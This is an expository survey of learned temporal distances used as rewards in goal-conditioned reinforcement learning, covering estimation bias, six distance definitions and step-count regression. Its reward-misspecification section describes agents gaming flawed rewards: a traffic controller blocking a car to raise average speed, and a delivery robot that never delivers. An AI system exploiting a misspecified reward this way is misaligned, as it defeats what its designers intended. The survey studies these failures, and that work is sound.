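# Learned temporal distances as rewards: bias, variance and reward misspecification in goal-conditioned control

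## What a learned temporal distance is and why agents use one as a reward

A temporal distance measures how many steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, use these distances to train agents that can reach many different goals. The agent learns to estimate the distance from records of its own movements, and it earns more reward the fewer steps it is estimated to have left. Nobody has to demonstrate the task or write a separate reward for each goal, but the reward can be wrong because it is an estimate.

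If a robot's goal in a maze is just behind a wall, it is near in a straight line but may be sixty steps away, because the robot has to walk to the end of the wall and back along the other side. A robot rewarded for reducing the straight-line distance would walk up to the wall and stay there. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) warn of this kind of local optimum in maze-like environments in *ChronoSRL*. Pixel differences between camera images are no better as a measure of distance. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated ball to reach goals around a wall from images, and tracked several distances along one successful run. Until the ball was close to the goal, the pixel difference between its view and the goal image fluctuated around one level, while the learned distance followed the number of steps remaining.

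Direction matters too. Dropping off a ledge takes one step, and climbing back may take many.

### The basic terms

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and velocity. An *action* is what the agent does in one step. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A *goal* here is usually a state to reach, and a *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as a second input, so one policy can serve many goals. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt. The *first arrival time* is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does.

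After each step the agent receives a numerical reward. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onwards. A *value function* gives the average return from each state under a particular policy.

### Why a reward for arrival gives no early guidance

The obvious way to make an agent reach a goal quickly is to give it a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) point out in *Search on the Replay Buffer* that, with no discounting, the value of a state under the best policy is exactly minus the expected number of steps to the goal. Maximising this objective therefore gets the agent to the goal in the fewest steps on average.

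A reward of −1 per step until the goal is reached doesn't help the agent choose between actions until it has reached the goal at least once. If attempts last 100 steps and none has succeeded, every attempt has returned −100, whether it ended beside the goal or in the far corner. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy task. The state is a string of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are already about a trillion states, and a standard deep-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits. A hand-written reward, minus the squared difference between string and target, would remove the difficulty, but writing such a formula requires knowing what closeness means in the task, and in the maze the natural formula leaves the robot facing the wall.

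A learned temporal distance could fill the gap, because an attempt that ended three steps short would receive a higher reward than one that ended thirty steps short. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the steps remaining and rewarded a robot for each decrease in the prediction. In one attempt to insert a peg into a socket, the prediction rises when the robot drops the peg and stays high while the robot grips it at an unusable angle. On a second robot platform, LanguageTable, practising with this reward for 10% more robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, whereas eight times as much demonstration data raised it only to 60%. They learned the distance from demonstrations, but an agent that can learn only from its own clumsy early attempts has much worse data to start with.

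### Learning about goals the agent was not pursuing

How can an agent know its distance to a goal that it has never reached? Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, found much of the answer: an agent on its way to one goal is collecting information about all the others. Her method, DG learning, estimates the expected number of steps from state *s* to goal *g* when the agent starts with action *a* and acts optimally afterwards. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, writes this quantity as a recursion. It is 0 when *s* = *g*, and otherwise

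$$DG^*(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} DG^*(s',a',g),$$

where *T* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. In words: one step, plus the shortest expected distance from wherever that step ends.

The goal appears in the recursion only as a label, and the probabilities *T* do not depend on it, so after each step the agent can update its estimates for every goal at once. Kaelbling reported that an agent using this all-goals updating learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning, the standard method of the time for learning action values. However, the method needs a lot of memory because its table has an entry for each combination of state, action and goal. A grid of 10,000 squares with four moves requires 400 million entries.

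Neural networks made the idea practical again because they can generalise across states and goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) was a precursor. *Temporal Difference Models* (2018) combined goal-conditioned value functions with reused experience, and in 2019 and 2020 several groups published methods for learning step distances.

This recycling is called *hindsight relabelling*. After a failed attempt, the agent stores the trajectory a second time, with the state where it ended as the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses to the right but would have gone in if the net had been further right. With relabelling, the agent solved the task with 50 bits, up from 13.

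Relabelled data are *off-policy*, meaning that they come from a different policy from the one the agent is learning about, because the agent was heading for a different goal when it collected them. *On-policy* data come from the policy the agent is learning about. The difference matters for distances because the recorded path may be much longer than necessary. If a robot wandered for 40 steps before reaching a doorway five steps from its start, 40 is the correct length of that path but greatly overestimates how many steps the robot needs to reach the doorway.

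### The learning loop

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, put the pieces together in a loop that many later methods vary:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records a trajectory.
2. It fits the distance function to the step counts in recent trajectories.
3. A person or a fixed rule chooses a goal from the states already visited.
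4. The agent trains its policy, with minus the learned distance to that goal as the reward.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved policy.

Researchers call this *self-supervised* because the training labels in step 2 come from the trajectories themselves, so nobody has to label the data by hand. If the agent was in one state at time 12 and in another at time 30, the label for that pair is 18. A trajectory of 100 steps contains 5,050 such pairs.

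Step 3 is not self-supervised, because step counts carry no information about which goal is worth reaching. Hartikainen and colleagues showed a user the final states of several recent attempts and asked which came closest to what the user wanted. Ten such choices were enough to train a real robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees from camera images in eight hours. They also tried always picking the most distant state, which needs no user and yields locomotion skills, but doesn't let anyone choose which skills are learned. People often also have to decide how close to the goal counts as arrival. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019) end an episode once the learned distance falls below a threshold. They say this threshold is difficult to set because the distance keeps changing as the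 policy does.

### One chain, two estimates

Step 2 can work in two ways. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* introduces them with a commuter who predicts how long it will take to get home. On leaving the office, she expects a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later it is raining, and she now expects the whole trip to take 40. She can wait until she is home and correct her first guess using the actual time, or she can correct it immediately towards 40 minutes, which is also a guess.

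Monte Carlo methods update an estimate only after the outcome is observed. For distances, this means *step-count regression*, which fits the distance to the step counts observed within a trajectory. *Bootstrapping* corrects one estimate towards another, and is the basis of temporal difference (TD) learning and Kaelbling's recursion.

We can compare them on a chain of three states, A, B and the goal G. The agent always moves from A to B. At each step from B, it reaches G with probability one half and otherwise stays at B. The true expected distances to G are 2 steps from B and 3 from A. Suppose the agent has recorded two attempts, A–B–G and A–B–B–B–G.

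Step-count regression averages the observed step counts. Reaching the goal from A took 2 steps the first time and 4 the second, so the estimate for A is 3. Counting from the first visit to B each time, it took 1 step and then 3, so the estimate for B is 2. Both estimates happen to equal the true distances exactly.

Bootstrapping works from single steps. The agent left A twice and landed in B both times, so the estimate for A is 1 plus the current estimate for B. Of the four steps it took from B, two led to G, where the distance is 0, and two led back to B. The new estimate for B is therefore 1 plus half the old one. If all estimates start at zero, repeated passes over the same data give:

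| Pass | Estimate from B | Estimate from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.75 |
| Limit | 2 | 3 |

*Bias* is the average error of an estimator over repeated datasets and training runs, and *variance* is how much its estimates scatter. A step count from a single attempt starting at A is 2 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time, 4 an eighth of the time, and so on. Its average is 3, so the bias is zero, but its variance is 2. The bootstrapped estimate after one pass is 1 whatever the agent recorded, so its variance is zero and its bias is −2. Real cases are less extreme, but the tradeoff is the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a bootstrapped target has low variance because it depends on only one random transition, and is biased because it contains the agent's current estimate. The bias shrinks as that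 estimate improves.

A time limit on attempts biases the average of whole-trajectory counts downward. If recording stops after three steps, only the counts of 2 and 3 remain, and their average is 2⅓. The longer attempts are *censored*, meaning we know only that arrival takes more than three steps.

With enough passes the two methods agree, so bootstrapping gains nothing on this particular chain. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove for finite Markov chains with plentiful data that bootstrapping's reduction in mean-squared error (variance plus squared bias) can be enormous or nonexistent, depending on how trajectories overlap. An example from Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*, shows why overlap helps. An agent picks one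 of *k* branches at random, and all the branches later merge. Only about *n*/*k* of *n* attempts use any one branch, so averaging whole outcomes there gives a variance *k* times as large as at the merging point. A bootstrapped estimate for the branch uses the estimate at the merging point, and so draws on all *n* attempts. But bootstrapping also spreads errors. If a network blurs values across a wall, bootstrapping carries the resulting error to states far from the wall.

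### An inaccurate distance and a wrong objective

Bias and variance concern whether the distance is accurate, which is a separate question from whether it makes a good reward. *Reward misspecification* means that maximising the reward produces behaviour other than the one intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it more broadly, counting a stand-in reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. The narrower definition is more useful here because a faulty ordering may not change what the agent ends up doing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed rewards and saw the true reward fall in five cases. In one of these, the reward for a traffic controller was average speed instead of short commutes. The larger policies learned to stop a car on the slip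 road so that motorway traffic never slowed to let it in, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute.

An inaccurate distance can be harmless. If every estimate is twice the true distance, every reward doubles and the best policy stays the same. Errors that change the order of states can change the best policy. One example is a false short distance through a wall, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a "wormhole". Some errors only slow the agent down. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad option whose reward is above the policy's current average but below the best option's reward. Maximising that reward would still lead to the best option, but a policy that already favours the bad one can stall near it. In a maze, a dead end that looks halfway to the goal would have this effect.

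Conversely, an agent can fail even when the distance is exact. Hartikainen and colleagues give a case with two routes. The short one takes two steps, but succeeds only with probability *p* and otherwise traps the agent permanently. The long one takes three steps and always succeeds. Their distance averages only over attempts that reach the goal, so for the short route it is 2 whatever *p* is. If *p* is 0.1, an agent that only minimises this distance takes the short route and fails nine times out of ten. More data would not help, because successful attempts on that route do take two steps. Bohlinger and Peters raise the same objection seven years later, so they do not let their policy follow the temporal distance directly.

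Even a distance that accounts for failure can make a bad reward. Minus the distance is a value, since it forecasts the steps to come, but step 4 of the loop uses it as a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this kind of confusion can be disastrous. In their three-state example, the agent must pass through a low-reward state to reach a high-reward one, from which it takes a long time to return. If the reward the agent optimizes credits the low-reward state even slightly for what it leads to, the agent stays there for ever and earns the lowest possible average true reward. A delivery robot could fall into a similar trap. Suppose each delivery sends it back to a depot ten steps away, and its reward at every step is minus the exact distance to the drop-off point. A full round earns −55 over 11 steps, or −5 per step. Waiting one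 step short of the drop-off earns −1 per step, so the robot does best by never delivering anything. If it could instead stay at the drop-off after arriving, earning 0 per step, the same reward would lead it all the way there.

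## Choosing which distance to learn

When every action always has the same result, the distance to a goal is the number of steps on the shortest route. If actions have random results, the number of steps varies between attempts, and some attempts may never reach the goal. Researchers have used at least six definitions of temporal distance, and which of two routes is shorter can depend on the definition. More data can't remove this dependence, because it only brings the estimate closer to whichever quantity the researchers chose.

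The two-route problem of Hartikainen and colleagues shows how these distances differ. The agent starts at *s* and first reaches the goal *g* at time *T*, and we assume it can stay there. On the safe route, *T* is always 3. On the risky route, *T* is 2 with probability *p*; otherwise the agent is trapped and *T* is infinite.

### Expected steps

The most direct definition is the *expected arrival time*, the average of *T* when the agent follows a policy π:

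$$m^\pi(s,g) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[T].$$

The *shortest-path distance* is the lowest expected arrival time that any policy can achieve:

$$d_{\text{sp}}(s,g) = \min_\pi m^\pi(s,g).$$

Eysenbach and colleagues use this definition, and Kaelbling's recursion computes the same quantity. In a deterministic world, that quantity is the smallest number of steps to the goal.

Under a fixed policy, an agent's movements form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Chebotarev and Deza (2018), in *Hitting Time Quasi-metric and Its Forest Representation*, describe the geometry of expected arrival times in such chains. They assume the chain is ergodic, which mainly requires that the agent can get from every state to every other. Expected arrival time is then a *quasimetric*, meaning that it is never negative, is zero only between a state and itself, and satisfies the triangle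 inequality, but may differ by direction. By the triangle inequality, the expected time from *s* to *g* is at most the expected time from *s* to a waypoint *w* plus that from *w* to *g*. An agent that knows the expected times of two short trips therefore has an upper limit on the expected time of the combined trip, even if it has never made that trip.

The two sides are equal exactly when every path from *s* to *g* passes through *w*. In the chain A–B–G the agent can't avoid B, so the distances of 1 and 2 steps add up to 3.

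That result covers one fixed policy, but a goal-conditioned policy behaves differently for each goal. It may get from *s* to *w* and from *w* to *g* quickly, yet take longer than those two trips combined when its goal is *g* from the start. Its expected arrival times then violate the triangle inequality. The shortest-path distance satisfies the inequality because it is a minimum over all routes from *s* to *g*, including those through *w*.

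Both definitions have problems when an attempt can fail. The expected arrival time of the risky route is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) × ∞, which is infinite for every *p* below 1, so it doesn't distinguish a route that fails once in a million attempts from one that succeeds once in a million. The shortest-path distance in the two-route problem is 3 unless *p* is exactly 1. An agent minimising expected time would choose a safe route of a million steps over a two-step route with any chance of failure. That may be right if the trap destroys the robot, but it is absurd if someone can carry the robot back to the start. Infinite distances are also awkward to learn because, as Eysenbach and colleagues note, a standard neural network cannot output an infinite value.

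### Averaging only over successes

The success-only average of Hartikainen and colleagues avoids infinite values. In terms of first arrival times, it is

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[T \mid T < \infty].$$

These methods condition the distance on reaching the goal because of how they sample training pairs. In a large or continuous state space, an agent has almost no chance of visiting two given states, so the methods take both states of each pair from the same trajectory. As a result, the agent reached the second state from the first in every training pair.

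This average favours the risky route, by 2 steps to 3, for every *p* above 0. Akella (2023), in the thesis *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, works out how much this can cost, using a version with one risky step against two safe ones. With a reward of −1 per step and *p* below the discount factor γ, choosing the risky route lowers the expected return by

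$$\frac{\gamma(\gamma-p)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If *p* is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the loss is about 88, although the safe route costs only 1.99. The loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The success-only average also breaks the triangle inequality. In another of Akella's examples, the agent has no choice of action. From state 1 it goes to state 2 with probability *p*, and from there to the goal with probability *p* or otherwise into a trap. If it doesn't go to state 2, it takes a detour that always reaches the goal in three steps. Whenever the agent gets from 1 to 2, it takes one step, and whenever it gets from 2 to the goal, it takes one step. The inequality would therefore put the goal at most 2 steps from state 1. But the average over successful trips from state 1 is

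$$\frac{2p^2 + 3(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)},$$

which is about 2.67 for *p* = 0.5. Each average comes from a different set of successful trips, so there is no reason for them to add up.

Step-count regression usually samples its pairs in a way that also counts every later visit to the goal, not just the first. Akella compares an action that reaches the goal after one step with probability 0.01, and never afterwards, with an action that is certain to reach it after one step and keeps the agent there. The average step count is 1 for the first action but higher for the second, because it includes all the later steps the agent spends at the goal. The action that fails 99% of the time therefore gets the shorter distance.

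Akella also tested the choice on simulated robot tasks. Agents that picked actions by a success-only distance failed at almost all of them, while those that used estimated probabilities of arrival solved all of them with a good success rate. The physics in such simulators is normally deterministic, so the randomness probably came mostly from the agents' own policies. So the success-only distance can fail even without a built-in trap, but we can't tell from this result how much of the failure came from ignoring risk.

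### When every policy can fail

The two-route problem is easy because one route always reaches the goal. If the three-step route also failed one time in five, both expected times would be infinite, and the "shortest path" would not single out either route. Akella, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in a workshop paper with the same title as the thesis, trace this difficulty to a conflict between two natural aims: arriving with the highest probability and arriving in the fewest expected steps. Minimising the number of steps only makes sense if the agent always arrives.

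Planning researchers had met this problem earlier. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) that if the agent can't rule out entering a state from which the goal is unreachable, every policy may have an infinite expected cost. They suggest assigning a finite penalty *D* to such dead ends when the loss from failure is limited. Their example is a traveller who risks a tight flight connection to get to a concert, and who loses only the price of the ticket if she misses it. For climbers on Mount Everest, who may die, they treat the penalty as infinite. The planner then maximises the probability of success first, and uses expected cost only to choose among policies that tie.

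In the original two-route problem with *p* = 0.9, a penalty of *D* steps brings the risky route's expected total to 2 + 0.1*D* steps. This is less than the safe route's 3 steps when *D* is below 10. With an infinite penalty, the safe route is better for every *p* below 1.

A finite penalty *D* for dead ends can give a state a higher expected cost than a dead end, even when the agent can still reach the goal from it. Suppose that a state's only action costs ε(*D* + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is then *D* + ε, while the dead end's is *D*. Kolobov and colleagues prevent this by letting the agent give up, at a cost of *D*, wherever its expected cost would be *D* or more.

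### Discounting

Discounting accounts for failure without a separate penalty. We can average γ^*T* instead of *T*, the number of steps to the goal. This value is 1 if the agent is already at the goal, is multiplied by γ for each step needed, and is 0 if the agent never arrives, so failed attempts no longer make the average infinite.

The risky route scores *p*γ² and the safe route γ³, so the risky route is better only if *p* exceeds γ. With *p* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the scores are 0.405 and 0.729. Dividing the logarithm of each score by the logarithm of γ converts it to steps, giving about 8.6 for the risky route and 3 for the safe one. The 8.6 is the risky route's 2 actual steps plus a penalty of about 6.6 for the chance of failure.

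This score is a special case of the *discounted probability* of being at the goal:

$$p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P^\pi(s_k = g \mid s_0 = s).$$

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, interpret such a sum as the probability that the agent is at *g* when the episode ends, if the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, the sum is exactly the average of γ^*T*. In a discrete world, the sum is also proportional to an ordinary value function, for a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the goal.

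In a continuous world with some randomness, the probability of reaching the goal state exactly is zero. One can count every state within a small radius as the goal, or use a probability density. A density can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm less than zero, so that logarithm can't serve as a distance without some correction.

The discount factor determines how much risk the agent accepts. With a reward of −1 per step, a failed attempt receives a total of −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 if γ is 0.9. In the two-route problem, this has the same effect as Kolobov and colleagues' penalty of 10 steps, making the risky route better only if *p* is above 0.9. But if the safe route takes nine steps, the same discount factor gives it a score of 0.387, below the risky route's 0.405. The agent then prefers an even chance of permanent failure to certain arrival seven steps later. With γ = 0.99, it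 would choose the safe route, which would score 0.914 against the risky route's 0.490.

Raising γ also reduces the proportional gain from arriving sooner. At γ = 0.99, arriving one step sooner raises the score by only about 1%, and Akella found that maximising the probability of arrival was a poor incentive to arrive quickly.

Discounting also changes the comparison between routes that always reach the goal. Akella shows that a route with a variable arrival time never scores lower than one with a fixed arrival time and the same average. For example, a route that takes 1 step or 9 with equal probability averages 5 steps, but with γ = 0.9 it scores the same as a route that always takes about 4.2. An agent that maximises the score will therefore choose it over a route that always takes 5.

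### The successor distance

The discounted probability mixes up how soon the agent arrives and how long it stays. Take three states in a row, 1 → 2 → 3, where the agent passes straight through state 2 and stays at state 3. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability of state 3 from state 1 is 0.81, which gives the correct distance of 2 steps. But the discounted probability of state 2 from state 1 is only 0.09, which gives a distance of 22.9 steps, because the agent leaves state 2 immediately. For the same reason, the distance from state 2 to itself is 21.9 steps instead of 0.

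Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, correct this by subtracting the goal's distance to itself. In the example, 22.9 − 21.9 leaves the correct distance of 1 step from state 1 to state 2. They call the result the *successor distance*:

$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g) = \min_\pi \log \frac{p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid g)}{p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid s)}.$$

The subtraction works because the discounted probability splits into two factors. To be at the goal at some later moment, the agent first has to get there, and after that its prospects are the same as if it had started there. So

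$$p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[\gamma^T]\; p^\pi_\gamma(g \mid g),$$

and the second factor cancels in the ratio. The successor distance is therefore the lowest value of −log 𝔼[γ^*T*] that any policy can achieve. Dividing it by log(1/γ) expresses it in steps. Since the agent can stay at the goal in the two-route problem, the correction is zero there, and the routes remain 8.6 and 3 steps long.

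Myers and colleagues' main theorem is that the successor distance is a quasimetric even when transitions are random. Their proof of the triangle inequality uses the fact that one way to get from *s* to *g* is to head for a waypoint *w* first and, once there, switch to the best policy for *g*.

1. If the agent reaches *w* and then *g*, its arrival time is the sum of the times for the two legs, so the discounts multiply: γ^(*T*₁ + *T*₂) = γ^*T*₁ × γ^*T*₂.
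2. Once the agent is at *w*, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there, so the averages multiply as well.
3. The agent may also happen to reach *g* before *w*, which can only raise its score. The score for going from *s* to *g* in this way is thus at least the product of the scores for the two legs.
4. The best policy for *g* does at least as well. The agent has to remember whether it has visited *w*, which an ordinary policy can't do, but for a single goal some policy without memory is always among the best.
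5. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, so *d*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *d*(*s*, *w*) + *d*(*w*, *g*).

Akella's counterexample shows how this distance differs from the success-only average. With *p* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, state 2 is 7.6 steps from state 1 and the goal is 7.6 steps from state 2, because the agent misses each half the time. The two distances add up to 15.2, which is more than the direct distance of 5.4.

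The successor distance also gives an answer when every policy can fail. If the three-step route succeeds four times out of five, it counts as 5.1 steps, against 8.6 for the even gamble. The distance is infinite only when no policy can reach the goal, a limitation that Myers and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem also covers only discrete states, although they apply the method to continuous ones. Because the distance depends on γ in the same way as the discounted probability, it still ranks the even gamble ahead of the certain nine-step route when γ is 0.9. The theorem guarantees that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but the user still has to choose how heavily to penalize failure.

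The minimum in the definition refers to the best possible policy, whereas recorded data reflect the policy that collected them. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, stress that a temporal distance is incomplete until one specifies which policy's steps it counts. Monte Carlo methods often estimate the distance for the data-collecting policy, while methods based on Q-learning usually aim to estimate it for the optimal one. The 2025 paper points out that Monte Carlo methods often perform better in practice, although the optimal distance sounds preferable. It is unclear whether estimating the distance for the wrong policy or accumulating errors through bootstrapping does more damage.

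The experiments in the 2024 paper offer some support for the new definition. The closest comparison is with Quasimetric RL, which learns a shortest-path distance using the same type of network, one that satisfies the triangle inequality by construction. In a two-dimensional navigation task with random transitions, agents using the successor distance reached about 80% of goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. With a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, the success rates were 74.5% for the successor distance and 51.5% for Quasimetric RL, but in one medium-sized maze they were almost equal, at 78.0% and 76.5%. Myers and colleagues attribute the improvement to using a distance that remains well defined under random transitions. But the two methods also train their networks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition.

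Other researchers have since used successor distances for longer tasks (*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) and extended them to teams, with a separate distance for each agent (*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, 2026).

### Commute time and actions that cannot be undone

All the distances so far depend on direction. *Commute time* adds the expected time there and the expected time back:

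$$c^\pi(s,g) = m^\pi(s,g) + m^\pi(g,s).$$

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues use half of this sum as their distance. It is the same in both directions, so a network can represent it by giving each state a position in Euclidean space. For random walks on undirected graphs, the states can always be placed so that the straight-line distance between any two is exactly the square root of their commute time.

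In the two-route problem, the risky route has an infinite commute time for every *p* below 1. The safe route also has an infinite commute time unless the agent can return from the goal. If the agent can walk back in three steps, the safe route's commute time is 6, and half of that is 3.

Commute time adds the steps to the goal and the steps back, so it can rank states wrongly when the way back is harder. Suppose the goal lies below a ledge. From the top, the agent can drop to the goal in one step, but climbing back takes nine, so half the commute time is 5. From another place on the ground, the goal is four steps away in each direction, so half the commute time is 4. An agent that uses this distance will judge itself closer to the goal on the ground than on the ledge, although it is three steps further away. If the agent cannot climb the ledge, the commute time from the top is infinite even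 though the goal is one step away.

Chebotarev and Deza show how little information is missing in the best case. For a random walk on an undirected graph, each state has a number *u* such that

$$m(s,g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c(s,g) - u_s + u_g\big).$$

If a round trip through any three states takes equally long on average in either direction, commute times and one extra number per state are enough to recover the expected time each way between any two states. An environment with a one-way drop does not meet this condition.

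Commute time also assumes that every trip has a return. *Commute Graph Neural Networks* (2024) states this explicitly for directed graphs, requiring a path from every node to every other. *A metric on directed graphs and Markov chains based on hitting probabilities* (2020) proposes an alternative to commute time for directed graphs, but it is also symmetric and requires an ergodic chain.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues make a similar assumption, and their way of estimating the distance hides cases where the assumption fails. They average over trajectories that contain both states. If the agent can drop from the ledge but not climb back, those trajectories contain only descents, so the estimate for the pair is one step instead of infinity. Because the distance is symmetric, the same estimate applies to the impossible climb.

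### Matching the distance to the setting

In a deterministic world with a reliable policy, the directed distances largely agree, so the easiest one to estimate is a sensible choice. If arrival times vary but the agent always arrives, expected arrival time has the clearest meaning. If the agent can fail permanently, the successor distance is the best-founded choice of the six, provided that γ reflects how bad a failure would be. Hartikainen and colleagues instead keep the success-only distance and train the agent to minimise its sum along the path, which makes risky actions less attractive. Commute time is suitable only where returning from the goal is about as easy as reaching it.

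| Distance | Deterministic transitions | Random transitions, arrival certain | Random transitions, failure possible | Actions that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path distance | Fewest steps | Lowest expected steps | Infinite if every policy can fail | Handles them; infinite where no route exists |
| Expected arrival time under a policy | Steps the policy takes | Expected steps | Infinite | Handles them; infinite if the policy never arrives |
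| Expected arrival time given success | Steps the policy takes | Expected steps | Ignores failures; can break the triangle inequality | Handles them; undefined where no trip succeeds |
| Commute time | Suitable if both directions are about equally long | Same condition | Infinite if either trip can fail | Infinite if there is no way back |
| Discounted probability | Correct steps if the agent can stay at the goal | Makes variable routes look slightly shorter | Finite; γ sets the price of failure | Handles them; probability 0 where no route exists |
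| Successor distance | Fewest steps | Makes variable routes look slightly shorter | Finite if some policy can succeed; γ sets the price of failure | Handles them; infinite where no route exists |

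## Estimating distances from recorded step counts

Once researchers have chosen a distance, they have to estimate it from trajectories, and the simplest way is to count steps. Hartikainen and colleagues call their version *dynamical distance learning* (DDL). From a trajectory of length *L*, they pick a random moment *i* and then a random moment *j* between *i* and the end. A neural network *d* takes the two states as input and learns to output the number of steps between them:

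$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\,i\sim[0,L],\; j\sim[i,L]}\Big[\big(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\big)^2\Big].$$

The mean minimises squared error, so with enough data the network outputs the average label for each pair of states. The training targets contain no learned estimates, so an error at one pair can't spread through them to other pairs as it can in bootstrapping. In a simple S-shaped maze, the distance DDL learned accounted for the walls and closely matched the true distance.

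The step counts depend on the policy that produced the trajectories, so the distance has to be fitted to recent data. Hartikainen and colleagues used the latest 10,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the task. Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, kept a million steps for training the policy but used only the latest 100,000 for the distance. Their network predicts a range of step counts instead of a single number, and the ranges widen as distances grow. They used these predictions to choose practice goals of suitable difficulty, not as a reward.

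Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, got fresh data without more robot time. Their agent, LEXA, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. LEXA runs its current policy inside this model and fits the distance to step counts in the imagined trajectories, so any error in the world model also affects the step counts. In a task with two blocks and two bins, training the distance on real trajectories instead gave slightly lower success. Duan, Cui and Zhu (2024), in *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, later used the same kind of distance as their reward.

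### Why the average label is not the distance

Step-count regression uses real outcomes, but it is biased when recordings end before an attempt reaches the goal. It would be unbiased if every attempt ran until it reached the goal, as in the chain A–B–G.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of reaching the goal at every step, whatever happened before. Its arrival times then follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 50. If each recording stops after 20 steps, only a third of the attempts reach the goal, and their average arrival time is

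$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid T\le 20] = 50 - \frac{20\times 0.98^{20}}{1-0.98^{20}} \approx 9.8.$$

More recordings of the same length only bring the estimate closer to 9.8. This bias arises because a state at time *i* can't have a label longer than *L* − *i*. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but did not find it a major limitation in practice, because it is smaller for short distances.

The same calculation for other distances shows that the estimates are accurate for nearby goals. With a 20-step window, a true mean of 5 steps is estimated as 4.8, a mean of 50 as 9.8 and a mean of 500 as 10.4. The order is still correct, but the 500-step goal looks only 6% further away than the 50-step goal. A reward built on these estimates would guide the agent well near the goal but hardly at all far from it, where it most needs guidance. Distinguishing 9.8 from 10.4 with reasonable confidence takes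 roughly 700 successful attempts at each goal. Only 4% of attempts at the further goal succeed within 20 steps, so it would need about 18,000 attempts.

Mendonca and colleagues partly correct for this by also pairing images from different trajectories and labelling these pairs with the maximum distance, which is the length of an imagined trajectory. Without such pairs, the agent learned more slowly. But the label can be wrong, because two states from different trajectories may be only a few steps apart.

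Failed attempts cause a separate bias that longer recordings don't remove. A robot that has fallen off a beam will never reach the far end, so the attempt supplies no label. The regression therefore estimates the average step count over successful attempts only, and a controller that minimizes this estimate favors risky routes.

Other errors make the labels too long. Suppose the agent reaches the goal after 5 steps and stays there until the recording ends at step 20. DDL can pair the starting state with the goal at any time from step 5 to step 20, so the average label is 12.5. This label gets longer as the agent gets better at staying at its goal. In this example, the average label for every state on the way is 7.5 steps too long, so the states are still ranked correctly by distance. But Akella's example of an action that reaches the goal only 1% of the time shows that counting later visits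 can reverse the order. Using only the first arrival avoids this error.

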